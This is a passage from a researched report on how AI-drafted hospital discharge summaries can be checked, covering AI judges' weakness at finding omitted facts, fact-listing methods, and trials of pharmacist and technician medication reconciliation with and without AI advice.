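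VeriFact may label a claim "not addressed" only because its search missed the right passage. Its accuracy rose as it retrieved more facts and was still rising at 50, the most the researchers' hardware could handle. A reviewer should therefore search the record before deleting a claim with this label.

CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare* lists further limits acknowledged in the published paper: the summaries came from one drafting model and one set of records, and the instructions to the models were fixed. The final data set, which Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) describe in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, has 13,070 labelled statements and verdicts from nine judge models. All nine are small, openly available models well behind the current best, so a newer judge's verdicts would probably match clinicians' more often. But VeriFact would still check only what the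 summary contains, which is its main limitation.

### Why checking models miss omissions

Asking a model whether a whole summary is accurate and complete is fast, but a model can give sensible overall ratings and still fail to notice that a particular allergy is missing. *Artificial Authority*, a 2026 review of AI judges in healthcare, describes a model that rated record summaries on nine qualities, including thoroughness. Its scores agreed well with those of physicians, and it took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for physicians.

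Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They work at Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools, and they designed one of the methods they recommend. The notes in their main experiments summarized primary and outpatient care consultations with actors or invented patients. The source for each note was a transcript of the conversation, not a full chart.

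The researchers needed notes that they knew were missing a particular fact. They could not use existing clinician-written notes as the standard, because all 98 they checked differed from the transcript in at least one material way. Instead, a model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, the list went through three model checks, and the researchers used it to repair the notes. On consultations the team had written itself, this method recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the human authors had listed.

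They then made 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact, and in 202 it had something added or altered. The main results use 495 of the pairs. Facts were hard to remove completely because about a third of them appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the team's checks. In some pairs the researchers deliberately left a fragment of the fact, or a full second mention, elsewhere in the note.

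Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a simple AI judge. The versions differed in whether the judge checked faithfulness alone or completeness as well, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether it was asked once or eight times. Fox and colleagues measured how often each version rated the flawed note below the clean one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

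In practice there is no clean copy of a note to compare it with. On single notes, the best version that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. One yes-or-no version flagged 42.3% of notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of complete ones. Explicitly telling another judge to report omissions raised its paired score slightly, from 0.505 to 0.556. Automated searches for a better prompt produced no usable judge at the same settings.

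This is probably because the model can search the transcript for an invented allergy, whereas the question "Is anything missing?" gives it nothing specific to look for.

The judges' weakness came partly from having to answer briefly and without reasoning first, as many commercial checkers do to save money. When the researchers let one of them reason first, its score on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.670. It also became better at detecting additions, so the gap between omissions and additions remained. A model from Google's Gemini family showed the same gap, although one version of it flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and less than 4% of complete notes.

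People may not share this weakness at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Reviewing messages is a different task from checking summaries, so this evidence is weak, but it suggests that a person should still look for omissions when a model flags none.

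### Listing the facts first

Detection improved when Fox and colleagues replaced the open question with many specific ones. In their method, a model reads only the transcript and lists the important facts, about 39 per consultation. A second pass removes duplicated or unsupported facts and grades the rest by importance. The model then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

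A simpler version without the grading scored 0.786 on omissions in pairs held back for testing, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the best of the eight simple judges. The researchers also found that one long prompt, written earlier by an automated search, could make a model list and check the facts in one answer, but only when the model had room to reason. The rule was to flag any note that scored below 10 out of 10.

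| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | What the reviewer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge giving a score | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Best simple judge answering yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% | A yes or no |
| Separate check of each listed fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact, its importance and a quotation |
| One long prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

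Both fact-listing methods did better on omissions that the researchers had graded critical, catching 39.7% with separate checks and 58.9% with the long prompt. The long prompt was also cheaper, at about 5 cents a note compared with 45 cents. But the separate checks are probably more useful for a reviewer with a narrow role. A technician who learns that a note may omit a clindamycin allergy can look for it and refer the problem to a pharmacist. If the technician knew only that the note scored 9 out of 10, they would have to reread all of it.

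Neither method catches enough omissions for a hospital to treat an unflagged note as complete. If 300 of 1,000 notes had an omission, separate checks would flag about 74 of them and miss 226, at the rates in the table. They would also flag about 19 complete notes. About 25% of the unflagged notes would still have an omission, compared with 30% of all notes before the check.

Most of the gain in detecting omissions came from having the model answer "present" or "absent" for each fact, rather than from the list itself. When the researchers gave a simple judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose only from 0.570 to 0.634. Averaging the answers would also hide omissions, because by the model's count, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. People may behave differently, but it seems sensible to have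 a reviewer mark each fact separately instead of reading the list and then judging the summary as a whole.

The list also has to be selective. A rougher method that listed about 62 facts per consultation, without auditing them, flagged 98.7% of complete notes, because a good note leaves many details out. When the main method counted missing facts of secondary importance, it flagged 59.0% of notes with an omission but also 35.7% of complete ones. Someone therefore has to decide which facts are critical, which is difficult even for a physician. A physician on the research team re-examined ten facts that had triggered flags and at first called only one critical, then six after considering more of the context. The same physician sided with the fact-listing method on all ten notes where its result differed from that of the best simple judge, but ten notes is a small sample and the physician had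 designed the study.

Checking a summary against a list of facts is a poor way to find invented content, because the true facts can all still be there when a false one is added. On additions and alterations, the score based on separate checks was 0.661, well below the simple judges. The long prompt avoided this problem and scored 0.978. A hospital that uses separate checks for omissions therefore needs another check for faithfulness.

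Both methods also missed nearly all omissions where the fact survived elsewhere in the note. Separate checks caught none of these 57 omissions, and the long prompt caught 4. The surviving mention was nearly always under a different heading. For example, an examination finding might be missing from the examination section but appear in the physician's reasoning. Less information is lost this way, but a reader who looks only in the usual place will miss the fact. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but have not tested this. Reviewers with a narrow focus could do this naturally. A pharmacist who looks for an allergy in the allergy list will notice that it isn't there, even if the narrative mentions it.

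### From a consultation to a hospital stay

Results on prepared notes did not carry over directly to real products. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from their separate audit of three commercial AI scribes. Separate checks flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and the long prompt flagged 85.1%, but their false alarm rates rose to 22.4% and 44.2%. These notes were less complete in general, so there was more to flag. After the researchers reset the long prompt's threshold, it caught 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission, with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. A hospital would have to set its own threshold using its own summaries.

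The content of the flags was more reliable. Separate checks flagged 45 of the notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of those 45, a flag identified the fact that the audit had found missing. The count of 34 is approximate because the researchers matched facts by their wording.

Summaries are harder to check against a hospital record than against a transcript, because the record contains many notes by different people, some of them contradictory, and a good summary leaves most of the text out. Software that tries to flag everything important can produce far too much for staff to read, as Bedi and colleagues found with discharge summaries.

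The closest test on hospital records is in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, where clinicians chose the key facts and ten models voted on whether each summary included them. On GPT-4o's summaries, the models' chance-corrected agreement with a panel of seven physicians was 0.81 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.67 between a single physician and the rest of the panel. The method also showed that GPT-4o included only 48% of the key facts when it wrote a summary in one step, and 65% when it worked through the notes one by one.

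This suggests that models can reliably look for a fact once someone has named it, but it doesn't show that they can choose the facts. The clinicians picked only three per patient, and the method could not detect any other omission. They picked them from the discharge summary that a physician had already written, which won't exist if AI writes the first draft. The researchers propose that in practice a clinician should name a few critical facts for each patient and let the models check the draft for them.

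### Choosing the help for each reviewer

Links and verdicts help a reviewer check what is in the summary, but only a list of facts can direct the reviewer to something missing. Suppose the draft for the heart failure patient had left out that her potassium reached 5.9 mmol/L. Even if every link worked and every remaining claim was correctly marked "supported", the pharmacist would not learn why the drug was stopped. If "potassium reached 5.9" were on a list, a technician could mark it absent and the pharmacist could decide whether to add it.

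A link to the evidence is probably enough for claims that need only a simple comparison, such as a weight or an appointment date, because the reviewer can check them without relying on a model's judgment. A model's verdicts are more useful when there are too many claims to check equally well, because reviewers can start with those labelled unsupported. They should still check some of the "supported" claims against the record, since people may accept a wrong verdict without looking.

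The list should be short and come from more than one source. A template can supply the facts that every heart failure summary needs, and a model can suggest others from the patient's record. The nurse and the pharmacist can each add what the next clinician must know about this patient, preferably before reading the draft, because a fluent account of the stay may make it harder for them to think of what it lacks.

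### When the drafting and checking models share blind spots

A second model adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the model that drafts the summary and the model that writes the checklist each overlook a certain kind of fact in 10% of cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the fact in about 1% of cases. If they fail on the same records, both will miss it in 10%, and the checklist will catch none of these omissions even though the reviewer sees every item ticked.

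In the VeriFact preprint, the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims. Chung and colleagues gave it different instructions for each job but did not measure whether it was too lenient with its own text. A model that misreads an abbreviation while drafting may well misread it the same way while checking.

Fox and colleagues faced a similar problem. The same model listed facts for their checks and built the answer key, which could have made their method look better than it is. But the rougher method, whose facts came from a different model, scored 0.801 on omissions in the same held-out pairs, so the shared model probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

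A checker from another developer should help with mistakes that are peculiar to one model. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, the ten models voting together agreed with physicians more closely than any single model did. But a vote can't recover a fact that all the models overlook, and the Gemini results show that models from different developers can have the same trouble with omissions.

Two different models will also make the same errors if they read the same incomplete or mistaken record. If a hospital leaves nursing notes out of the drafting model's input, it should at least give them to the checker. The model that writes the checklist should not see the draft, so that the draft can't influence which facts it picks. Neither precaution helps when the record is wrong, such as when it still lists a tablet that the patient no longer takes. A pharmacist can call the patient's pharmacy to check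 the record against a source that neither model has read.

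## Checking medication content with pharmacists and pharmacy technicians

The medication section, which scored worst in the Ghent study, is the strongest candidate for review by someone other than the physician. At least 25 randomized trials have tested medication reconciliation, a standard procedure pharmacists use to check medicines. These trials didn't involve AI, so they don't show how well pharmacists would do when given an AI's draft or advice.

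### How reconciliation works at discharge

Three lists of medicines matter when a patient leaves hospital: those she took before admission, those the ward gave her, and those she is to take after discharge. Reconciliation starts with the first list, which the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Medication reconciliation standard operating protocols (SOPs)* calls the "best possible medication history" when it is accurate and complete.

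Compiling a patient's medication list usually takes several sources. *Improving admission medication reconciliation with pharmacists or pharmacy technicians* (Pevnick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) describes how staff did it at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. They usually began with any list in the record system from an earlier visit. Then they interviewed the patient, family and caregivers, and looked at pill bottles, handwritten lists and nursing facilities' administration records. If these sources clearly matched, the staff stopped there. In most cases they also had to contact pharmacies, relatives or the patient's other doctors until they had resolved every question.

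The reviewer then compares the history with the ward's orders and the discharge list. Kirwan, Allen and colleagues (2025) checked discharge prescriptions this way at a Dublin hospital in *The impact of collaborative pharmaceutical care on hospital discharge medication error prevalence*. They took the pre-admission list, accounted for every change made during the stay, and compared the result with the prescription.

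Each difference then needs a label. A WHO reconciliation guide uses "intentional", "intentional but undocumented" and "unintentional". According to *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in Hospital Admission Medication Reconciliation*, a justified, documented change is not an error, but an undocumented one is a potential problem even if the decision was right. An undocumented decision looks the same as a mistake on a medication list, so the Dublin researchers asked the ward's pharmacist or the treating team which it was.

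Finally, someone has to correct the list. Under Dublin's standard service, the pharmacist noted a discrepancy in the record and had to get a doctor to act on it. In the model that Kirwan and colleagues tested, the pharmacist could change the ward's drug chart directly and help write the discharge prescription, which a doctor co-signed.

Suppose the invented heart failure patient was taking ramipril for her heart and atorvastatin for her cholesterol, as well as spironolactone. Suppose also that the ward gave her zopiclone to help her sleep.

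| Medicine | At home | In hospital | Discharge list | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone | Daily | Stopped on day 3 for high potassium | Absent, with a plan to restart after a potassium test | None: intentional and documented |
| Ramipril | Daily | Stopped on day 3, no reason in the notes | Absent | Ask the prescriber for the reason and any plan to restart |
| Atorvastatin | Nightly | Given nightly | Absent | Ask the prescriber: probably forgotten |
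| Zopiclone | Not taken | Given from night 2 | Nightly | Ask the prescriber: probably meant only for the stay |

A trained technician could fill in every column but the last. That work requires care, some interviewing skill, and enough knowledge to recognize a brand name and a generic name as the same drug. The last column requires judgment. A pharmacist can guess that the ramipril was stopped to protect the patient's kidneys, but only the prescriber can confirm it.

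A drug that everyone intended to prescribe can pass reconciliation and still be wrong for the patient, because reconciliation doesn't assess whether a drug is a good choice. *Evaluation of the Effect of a Safe Medication Strategy* uses the term "medication review" for the separate task of evaluating a patient's medicines for problems such as unsuitable drugs.

### The Alfred Hospital trial

The most striking evidence for having pharmacists handle medication content comes from the Alfred Hospital in Melbourne. Tong, Roman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing medication errors in hospital discharge summaries*, studied 832 patients discharged from its general medical unit between March and July 2015. The unit had four subunits with similar staffing, and patients went to whichever had a free bed. In two randomly chosen subunits, pharmacists wrote the medication plan in the discharge summary, while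 in the other two, doctors wrote the whole summary as usual.

The pharmacists' plan listed all the patient's medicines, gave the reasons for starting, stopping or changing any of them, and recorded known adverse reactions. An assessor who had not treated the patients then looked for errors in both sets of summaries. A panel of two physicians and a pharmacist rated the risk of each error without knowing which group it came from.

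| | Standard summaries | Pharmacist-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 431 | 401 |
| Summaries with at least one medication error | 265 (61.5%) | 60 (15.0%) |
| Summaries with a high-risk or extreme-risk error | 48 (11.1%) | 6 (1.5%) |
| Summaries with five or more errors | 57 (13.2%) | 4 (1.0%) |
| Omitted drugs | 547 | 71 |
| Wrong frequencies | 211 | 13 |
| Wrong or unnecessary drugs | 75 | 3 |
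| Wrong doses | 65 | 9 |

On these figures, a pharmacist would have to write about two plans to prevent one faulty summary, and about ten to prevent one with a high-risk or extreme-risk error. Omitted drugs made up about 60% of the errors in the standard summaries. Some summaries also listed drugs as current after the ward had stopped them, including spironolactone in a patient with a kidney injury and warfarin in a patient who kept falling. A reviewer who compared such a summary with the list from before admission would not find the error, because the drug is on both.

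The assessor knew who had written each summary and may have looked harder for errors in the doctors' work. The blinded panel could play down errors the assessor reported but could not add any the assessor had missed. Based on earlier audits, Tong and colleagues had expected errors in about 30% of standard summaries, and the assessor found twice that rate. Still, bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the pharmacists' plans had contained errors as often as the doctors' summaries, the assessor would have had to miss every error in about three quarters of the faulty plans.

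Each group had only two subunits, so some of the difference could also be due to the particular teams working in them. However, the groups had similar patients and similar staff numbers and seniority.

The Alfred already had an extensive pharmacy service, with a pharmacist involved in every discharge during working hours. The trial included only patients discharged during those hours, so the benefit might be larger at a hospital with fewer pharmacists. But the high error rate in the standard summaries suggests that involving a pharmacist in the discharge does little to prevent errors in the text unless the pharmacist is responsible for it. Tong and colleagues don't say whether the pharmacists in the control group read the finished summaries.

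### Writing the list or checking it

The Alfred's pharmacists wrote the medication plan themselves, so the trial supports having pharmacists write the medication section more directly than it supports having them check an AI draft. A pharmacist who has compiled the medication history knows what should be on the list, but one who starts from a draft may check every entry without noticing that atorvastatin is missing.

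There is much less evidence on checking. In *Pharmacist Discharge Medication Review Prevents Errors and Potential Patient Harm*, Le, Zheng and colleagues describe a four-week pilot in which pharmacists reviewed discharge lists prepared by senior resident physicians. They identified 40 errors in 31 patients and judged that 58% could have caused serious harm. Duplicate drugs, wrong lengths of treatment and obstacles to getting the medicine, such as insurance coverage, accounted for 70% of the errors. The pilot shows that pharmacists can find important errors in a physician's list, but not what share of the errors they found, because nobody independently counted the ones they missed.

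*Evaluating time-based outcomes of a pharmacist–doctor collaborative discharge medication reconciliation model* (Soudah, Percival and colleagues, 2026) describes another arrangement, tried on two wards of an Australian hospital. Pharmacists drafted the reconciliation and prescriptions, and a doctor reviewed and authorized them. Reconciliation was complete for 90.2% of 51 patients, compared with 67.7% of 65 patients in the weeks before the change. The typical patient's wait between confirmed discharge and leaving the ward also fell by 78 minutes.

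The draft took the pharmacist a median of three minutes, but that understates the whole job because a pharmacist had already completed the admission history for 84.3% of these patients by the time staff confirmed the discharge. The study was small and not randomized, and it measured whether reconciliation was finished, not whether the lists were right. Doctors made fewer adjustments to the pharmacists' drafts than they had made to reconciliations under the old system, which could mean that the drafts were better or that doctors looked at them less critically.

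A hospital that uses AI could follow the Alfred's example and have the pharmacist write the medication section while the model drafts the rest. If the model drafts everything, the pharmacist should reconcile the medicines before opening the draft, then compare the draft with the reconciled list. Either way, the pharmacist also needs to see any mention of drugs in the rest of the summary.

### Fewer discrepancies, uncertain benefit to patients

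One hospital's result is weak evidence of what reconciliation achieves elsewhere. The international research organization Cochrane pooled the randomized trials published up to January 2018. Its review, *What interventions improve the accuracy and continuity of medication lists*, covers 25 trials with 6,995 participants in eight countries. Pharmacists carried out the reconciliation in 23 of the trials. In the table, a risk ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with reconciliation than with usual care. If the range in brackets includes 1, the difference could be due to chance.

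| Outcome | Trials | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one discrepancy | 20 | 0.53 (0.42–0.67) | Very low |
| Preventable harm from a medicine | 3 | 0.37 (0.09–1.57) | Very low |
| Any harm from a medicine | 4 | 1.09 (0.91–1.30) | Low |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.72 (0.44–1.18) | Moderate |
| Emergency visit or readmission | 4 | 0.78 (0.50–1.22) | Very low |

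Patients whose medicines were reconciled were about half as likely to have a discrepancy, but the reviewers called even this effect uncertain because they had very little confidence in the underlying trials. They found no clear benefit in any outcome that patients would notice.

Later studies have also found fewer medication discrepancies without a clear improvement in patient outcomes. In the non-randomized study *Evaluation of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation at county hospitals in China*, 65.7% of patients who received reconciliation had a discrepancy at discharge, compared with 79.8% of those who did not. Readmission rates were similar, at 9.6% and 10.4%.

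The largest recent trial measured only patient outcomes. In *Pharmacist-Led Discharge Care to Reduce Postdischarge Health Care Utilization*, Pevnick, Kennelty and colleagues (2026) randomized 6,478 stays at two US hospitals by older patients who took many medicines or several high-risk ones. In one group, pharmacists reviewed and reconciled the medicines at discharge, taught the patient about them and telephoned afterwards. Within 30 days, 25.6% of this group had an unplanned emergency visit or hospital stay, compared with 26.4% of the usual-care group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

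The trial's result does not show that checking medicines is useless, because the trial tested only what discharge work adds to the full history and reconciliation that the hospitals aimed to give both groups at admission. About 30% of the usual-care group also received discharge reconciliation, and many patients in the program group missed parts of the program. The program may have helped patients who had trouble understanding their medicines or taking them as prescribed. Their rate of unplanned returns to the same hospital was 18.3% with the program and 28.8% without it. But staff assessed more patients for such trouble in the program group than in the usual-care group, so the two sets of patients may not have been comparable.

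Kirwan and colleagues' 2014-2015 trial in Dublin shows how easily pharmacists' work at discharge can be missed. In a pilot at the same hospital, the share of patients with a clinically significant discharge error had fallen from 15.8% to 0.9%. The hospital then extended the service without hiring more pharmacists, and only 6 of the 251 patients in it had any discharge planning or reconciliation from a pharmacist. Clinically significant errors affected 37 of the 235 patients who could be assessed, compared with 49 of 197 under standard care, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

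One of those factors was whether a pharmacist had been involved in the patient's care. The new service was meant to involve pharmacists, so adjusting for this may have removed part of its effect. The safer conclusion is that the trial barely tested discharge reconciliation. A hospital that assigns the medication section to pharmacists has to give them time for it on the day of discharge, when the final medication list exists.

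Most medication errors also do no harm, so a benefit to patients is hard to detect. Pevnick, Nguyen and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.9% of errors in admission orders cause harm during the stay. In their own trial, there were about 320 such errors per 100 patients under usual care, and pharmacists reduced this to about 60. At 0.9%, that reduction would prevent two or three cases of harm per 100 patients. The 2026 trial would have needed 9,776 patients to reliably detect a difference of 2.5 percentage points, but it enrolled far fewer. Other estimates of harm are much higher. *Effectiveness of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation on medication errors at hospital discharge* cites research in which unintentional discrepancies at admission led to harm in a fifth of cases.

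Judging the treatment may help patients more than comparing lists does. Cochrane's *What are the benefits and risks of medication reviews for hospitalised adults?* (2023) found that readmissions were 7% lower with medication review (risk ratio 0.93, 0.89–0.98). The reviewers had moderate confidence in this result and found little or no effect on deaths. The estimated reduction is smaller than the one for reconciliation, but much more precise because it comes from 17 trials with 9,561 patients. The two reviews don't compare the methods directly.

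Emadi, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Medication Management Strategies at Hospital Admission*, reviewed 19 randomized trials and found that reconciliation alone did little to reduce errors or harm from medicines. Results were better when a pharmacist and a doctor wrote the drug orders together, although this had no significant effect on readmissions or deaths. *Impact of Partnered Pharmacist Medication Charting (PPMC) on Medication Discrepancies and Errors* reports that, in one emergency department, giving the doctor an early medication history did not improve the main outcomes, while having the pharmacist and doctor write the orders together reduced clinically significant errors. These findings suggest that a correct medication list helps only if it changes what the doctor orders.

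Discrepancies are the most relevant outcome for a hospital that wants accurate summaries, and the evidence on them favours pharmacists despite its weaknesses. The hospital should not expect pharmacist checking to reduce readmissions.

### Histories taken by technicians

Pharmacists are expensive and often scarce, so it matters how much of the work technicians can do. Pevnick, Nguyen and colleagues tested this at Cedars-Sinai in early 2014. They randomized 306 patients with complex medical needs to three groups. The patients had an average of 15 medicines in their records. In one group, a pharmacist took the medication history in the emergency department before the doctor ordered any drugs. In another, a pharmacy technician did this. The third group received usual care, in which nurses and physicians took histories with varying thoroughness.

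The next day, expert pharmacists took more careful histories for 278 of the patients, and the researchers used these as the standard.

| Average per patient | Usual care | Pharmacist | Technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the history | 8.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Resulting errors in drug orders | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Severe or life-threatening errors in drug orders | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The technicians did about as well as the pharmacists. The trial was too small to prove the two equal, and its results are consistent with a difference of about half an error per patient in either direction. The experts knew which group each patient was in and started from the first history, so they may have missed some of its errors. This could exaggerate the advantage over usual care, but it is less likely to hide a large difference between technicians and pharmacists.

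Each technician presented the history to a pharmacist, who decided whether it needed more work and entered it into the record. The errors were counted after this review, so the counts don't show how accurate the technicians were without it. The study therefore tested supervised delegation, not sandwiching, but it is still the closest evidence from a setting without AI that less-trained staff can do a defined part of the medication check.

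Technicians and pharmacists received the same training for the narrow task of taking medication histories, usually 8 to 16 hours of instruction. They then watched an expert take at least five histories and took at least five themselves under supervision, continuing until the expert judged them competent. Technicians averaged 79 minutes per patient and pharmacists 59, although this difference could be due to chance. Using technicians saved no money once the researchers counted the cost of having pharmacists supervise them.

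Broader clinical training doesn't seem to make up for a lack of time or practice at taking medication histories. *What is the evidence that a pharmacy team working in an acute or emergency medicine department improves outcomes*, a systematic review, includes a study of 204 patients at one community hospital in the US state of Georgia. Pharmacy technicians' medication histories were accurate for 94.1% of patients and nurses' for 57.8%. The researchers used existing records and did not randomize anyone, so the two groups of patients may have differed. But the gap is large and suggests that a hospital should choose reviewers for their practice at a particular check as well as their profession.

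At discharge, a technician could compile the medication history and mark every difference between the three lists, leaving the pharmacist to decide what each difference means. The Cedars-Sinai trial covered only admission, so a hospital would have to test this. The technician would also have to follow changes through the whole stay, which is harder than finding out what the patient took at home.

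### What a pharmacist can't settle from the list

Even an expert pharmacist can't recover the reason for a medication change if nobody wrote it down. Garcia, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Medication information completeness in discharge summaries from a Norwegian rural hospital*, examined 240 summaries from 2019. The summaries gave a reason for 72.2% of stopped drugs, 58.6% of new ones and 50.4% of changes to dose or timing. Another 32 drugs were missing from the discharge list with no explanation.

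The summaries contained 91.7% of the medication information that national criteria required. The hospital's software automatically filled in details such as the drug's name, strength and form, but it could not supply the reasons for decisions. A medication section can therefore look complete without these reasons, which the next clinician most needs to know.

Doctors who receive such summaries have to investigate. In *Primary Care Physicians’ Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries*, one physician described patients who came home without their thyroid medicine. They had been told to "hold" it and didn't know why. Another physician said that drugs are often left off by mistake, which makes it hard to recognize a deliberate decision to stop one. A pharmacist interviewed for *Communication barriers faced by pharmacists when managing patients with hypertension* similarly said that discharge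 summaries often don't indicate changes, so it is hard to tell whether a medicine should continue.

An AI draft could make this worse by supplying a plausible reason. If the patient's ramipril was stopped on the day her creatinine rose, a model might write that her kidney injury was the reason. That may well be true, but the doctor could have stopped it for low blood pressure or a cough, and the reason affects the decision about restarting it. The pharmacist should look for the reason in the notes and, if it isn't there, ask the prescriber. If the pharmacist can't reach anyone before the patient leaves, writing "reason not documented" is safer than guessing.

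The reason for a decision is easier to record when the decision is made. *Evaluating medication discrepancies and harm* compared matched patients in a statewide health system and found fewer undocumented discrepancies when pharmacists prescribed together with doctors. The discrepancies rarely had the potential to cause serious harm in either group, but a pharmacist who takes part in the decision doesn't have to reconstruct it on the day of discharge.

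The patient or the physician has to answer other questions. A pharmacy's records show which tablets the patient collected, but she may have stopped taking them. If the plan is to restart spironolactone after a potassium test, someone has to agree to order the test and act on the result, and comparing medication lists does not show whether anyone has agreed.

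## How AI advice changes pharmacists' accuracy

Pharmacists already find many medication errors without AI. A model's advice could help them find more, but it could also lead them to abandon a correct decision or look less carefully at drugs the model hasn't flagged. Three experiments measured pharmacists' accuracy with and without AI advice. None used discharge summaries, and the tasks ranged from complicated inpatient prescriptions to photographs of pills, so a hospital has to consider which resembles its own medication check.

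### Finding errors in complicated cases

For *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 fictional hospital cases containing 91 prescribing errors, which they adapted from errors on file at their Singapore hospital. A typical case had 13 drug orders. Six pharmacists, four of them with two to five years' experience, each reviewed seven or eight cases alone and another seven or eight with a model's written review attached. To get credit for an error, a pharmacist had to identify the drug and the problem and propose a suitable remedy.

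The pharmacists found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with AI. However, there were very few pharmacists and their scores varied widely. The differences between pharmacists alone, AI alone and the two together could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.38). In an earlier test on the same cases, the AI alone found 51% of the errors.

The advice may have helped most with dangerous errors. With AI, pharmacists found 66% of the errors that an expert panel thought could cause serious harm, about one and a half times the share they found without it. The AI alone found 52%. Pharmacists also seem to have filtered out many of the AI's false alarms. In the earlier test, 35% of the problems the AI reported matched the panel's list, compared with 57% of the problems pharmacists reported with its help.

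Dosing errors were the exception, as pharmacists found 52% of them alone but only 43% with AI. Dosing practice differs between hospitals and regions, and Ong and colleagues point out that the model's training wasn't limited to current dosing guidelines. The pharmacists could consult the hospital's own guidelines. The researchers didn't give the model guidelines or drug monographs because its accuracy had fallen slightly when they tried it. A pharmacist who assumed a dose was correct because the model hadn't flagged it might not have opened the guideline. However, the researchers didn't report how often pharmacists gave up a right answer, and in such a small study the drop could also be due to chance.

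The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, and much stronger models exist now. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) reports that the leading models of its time outperformed clinical pharmacists on a range of prescription-review tasks, especially answering complex multiple-choice questions and recognizing errors. A current model would probably find well over half of the errors in the Singapore cases, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much a pharmacist would add to such a model.

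### Reviewing real prescriptions

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, found a much larger benefit at a teaching hospital in Shanghai. Two junior pharmacists each reviewed the same 213 outpatient prescriptions. For each prescription, one pharmacist used AI and the other did not, and they swapped roles halfway through. The model was Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba that ran on the hospital's own server. For each drug, software looked up the official package insert and gave the text to the model. Two senior pharmacists who had not seen the results decided which prescriptions were inappropriate, and a third settled disagreements.

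| | Pharmacist alone | AI alone | Pharmacist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate prescriptions caught (of 62) | 34 (55%) | 62 (100%) | 61 (98%) |
| Appropriate prescriptions wrongly flagged (of 151) | 9 (6.0%) | 15 (9.9%) | 5 (3.3%) |
| All prescriptions judged correctly (of 213) | 176 (82.6%) | 198 (93.0%) | 207 (97.2%) |
| Pharmacist's average time per prescription | 2.33 minutes | None | 1.12 minutes |

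Most of the improvement came from the AI, which alone judged 22 more prescriptions correctly than the pharmacists did alone. The pharmacists then dismissed 10 of its 15 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one real problem, a net gain of nine. The juniors may have done even better, because when the senior pharmacists re-examined the disputed prescriptions, no longer blinded, they decided that three of the five "false alarms" the juniors had accepted were real problems.

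The researchers drew a random sample of prescriptions, so the errors were ones that doctors at the hospital had made, rather than planted ones. But 51 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions included the same kind of error, a drug that didn't suit the recorded diagnosis. Eleven had a dosing error, five had duplicate treatment, and none had a clinically significant drug interaction or a confirmed contraindication. A typical prescription listed only two drugs.

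A package insert can settle many questions of this kind, and Chinese regulations make it the binding reference, so the model had close to an ideal source. Without the inserts, the model made false statements about 42 of the prescriptions, and 19 of the statements were wrong dosing advice. With the inserts, it made false statements about 10, of which 8 concerned interactions. Using the inserts may be why the pharmacists found all 11 dosing errors with AI, up from 5 alone, whereas the Singapore pharmacists had got worse at finding them.

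However, the model was given only each prescription, without the patient's kidney function, allergies or earlier medicines. For the invented heart failure patient, a system like this could confirm that furosemide 40 mg is within the labelled range but could not detect that her potassium level made spironolactone dangerous.

The experiment also couldn't show what pharmacists do when the AI misses an error, because by the experts' first judgment it missed none. With AI, the pharmacists judged 66 prescriptions inappropriate, all of which the AI had flagged. They may have read the 136 unflagged prescriptions carefully and found nothing wrong, or barely read them. Reviewing took less than half as long with AI, partly because pharmacists could see from the flags where to look. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may neglect unflagged prescriptions.

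### When the advice is wrong

Good models seldom give wrong advice on easy tasks, so researchers studying its effects have to make it more common. Lester, Rowell and colleagues did this with 30 US pharmacists in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025). The pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference picture, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with help from image-recognition software. All saw the software's predictions of whether the pill's imprint, color, shape and score line matched. Half also saw how certain each prediction was.

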